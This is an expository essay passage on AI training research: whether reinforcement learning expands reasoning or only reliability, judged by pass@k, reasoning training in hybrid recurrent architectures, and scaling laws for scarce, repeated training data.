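Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model solve familiar ones more often. Yue and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

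pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first in 20 percent of attempts and the second in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1, the ordinary average score, rises from 11 to 40 percent. But its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from nearly 100 percent to 50, because the original model almost always solves both problems within 256 attempts and the trained model solves only the first.

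Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, and found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

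The original models might have guessed some answers, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model on 23. Guessing is even less likely to explain success in programming, where a solution must pass all the tests.

Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. On new problems of the same kind, each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Even if the original model sets an upper limit, these methods were far from reaching it.

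Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions outperformed the original model no matter how many attempts each was given, so its architecture and size hadn't set the earlier limit. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it can't explain how the best model improves.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. A curriculum presents tasks in a planned order, often from easy to hard. This could help when every solution in a group fails. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from one in a million to one in a hundred, and ordinary training on it could then begin. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much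 longer training would overtake the original model, and suggested that tasks with many rounds of action and feedback might produce new abilities.

On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability becomes less useful. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will finish about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will finish about 60 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that produces this improvement may add no new skill at any single step, yet only the improved model can do the task in practice. Picking out the one success in 70,000 would require a reliable checker, which many real tasks don't have.

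Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that moderate amounts of reinforcement learning mostly improved reliability in open models of 2024 and 2025. They don't establish a limit for later models, whose developers may have spent far more on this training. If the original model does limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, progress would still depend on pre-training and its supply of text.

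### Reasoning training in other architectures

The table of model pairs shows gains from reasoning training for several developers. It can't establish that the training works across architectures, because V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 all use full attention and the closed models' designs are secret.

Hybrids with recurrent layers can also become strong reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143.1, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Plus 147.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 157.3. Two models that use only attention, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 147.8 and 149.2. All five did better than Kimi K2, whose score of 140.6 was the highest among the ordinary models in the table of model pairs. But they are newer than Kimi K2 and may have had other advantages, so their scores don't show how much each gained from reasoning training.

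The gain might differ between architectures for two reasons. A recurrent layer needs less memory to generate long texts, so a hybrid can write more intermediate steps with the same amount of memory. But a model that reasons at length has to find what it wrote earlier, and recurrent layers are weak at exact recall.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, measured this weakness by converting trained transformers into hybrids. They replaced most of the attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the hybrid to imitate the original transformer. To decide which attention layers to keep, they put each one back into an otherwise recurrent model and measured how much closer the model's predictions came to the original's. In 3-billion-parameter models, a single attention layer preserved nearly all of the original's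 performance on short common-sense questions. Recall from long texts improved steadily as they kept more attention layers.

| Original transformer | Its RULER score | Hybrid with 25% attention layers | Hybrid with 33% attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 87.4 | 54.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94.5 | 85.8 | 91.1 |

Li and colleagues describe recall as a key bottleneck for converted hybrids that use more computation on each answer. But they didn't test reasoning training, and hybrids trained from scratch may recall better. The larger model also lost much less than the smaller one.

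Their method makes it easier to move abilities between architectures. Choosing the layers took 5 to 6 billion tokens, compared with the trillions that developers use for pre-training. If a converted hybrid keeps what the original model learned, developers could switch architectures without repeating all of the original training.

Olmo Hybrid's weak reasoning scores don't show whether hybrids gain less from reasoning training, because Merrill and colleagues tuned the model with a recipe developed for the transformer. A direct test would be to give Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart the same amount of reinforcement learning, tune the settings separately for each, and compare how much each improves.

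If every architecture gained about equally, the result would support both readings. It would suggest that next-token prediction had held all the architectures back in the same way, and it would show that developers could get past this limit without finding a new architecture. But many companies would be relying on the same method, so progress could stall for all of them at once.

### Better data and scarce data

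Reasoning training may also have eased the shortage of text. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but the model writes the solutions itself. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough pre-training data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. The largest computation-equivalent gains may therefore correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out.

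Choosing better text is another way to change what a model learns. Mayilvahanan and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that changing the training text made a large difference to test results. They also cite earlier studies of models that connect images with text. Most changes to those models did little for their performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, whereas more diverse training data helped considerably. Choosing better data doesn't require a larger model or a longer training run, although filtering the data takes effort and computation.

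When no more good data is available, developers can train on the same examples several times. The usual scaling law can't describe this because it doesn't distinguish new examples from repeated ones. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that does:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of different training examples and T the total number of examples seen, including repeats. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens is the natural logarithm of 2,000, or about 7.6. The remaining letters, apart from E, are constants fitted to the results. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a model learns details of its examples that don't apply to new ones.

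Repeating the data increases T and so reduces the second term, but it leaves the third unchanged. A larger model reduces the first term and increases the third. For a fixed dataset, there is therefore a best model size, however long the training lasts. Setting the derivative of the first and third terms to zero gives

N* = (αa × D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

With invented exponents of α = γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, ten times as many different examples would make the best model ten times larger and halve the lowest value of h. More computation alone could not lower h that far.

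Bryant and Liu tested the formula on perceptrons, convolutional networks, transformers and Fourier neural operators (networks for physical simulation). They also fitted it to five published sets of language-model results. In 16 of 18 tests, it predicted results for larger budgets or datasets better than any of the five rival formulas. This suggests that scarce data limits very different architectures in the same general way. But each of the four architectures learned a different task, so the experiments can't show which one makes the best use of scarce data. Bryant and Liu also caution that each set of constants applies to only one combination of architecture, dataset and training recipe, any of which might be improved.

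A new training task might change those constants. For example, a diffusion language model learns to restore tokens hidden at random throughout a passage, instead of always predicting the next one. Different tokens are hidden each time the model sees the passage, so the prediction task changes even though the text is the same. This could reduce overfitting, much as randomly flipping and cropping images did for Bachmann and colleagues' perceptrons.

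Diffusion training probably requires more computation. A next-token model learns from every position in a passage on each pass, while a diffusion model learns only from the hidden ones and may need many more passes. The better task can therefore depend on whether a comparison limits the text or the computation. If diffusion does better when both models have the same text and unlimited passes, it gets more from scarce data, but a next-token model could still be the better choice for a developer with few chips. A fair comparison should also train the next-token model on altered copies of its text, since the benefit may come from the variation and not from diffusion itself.
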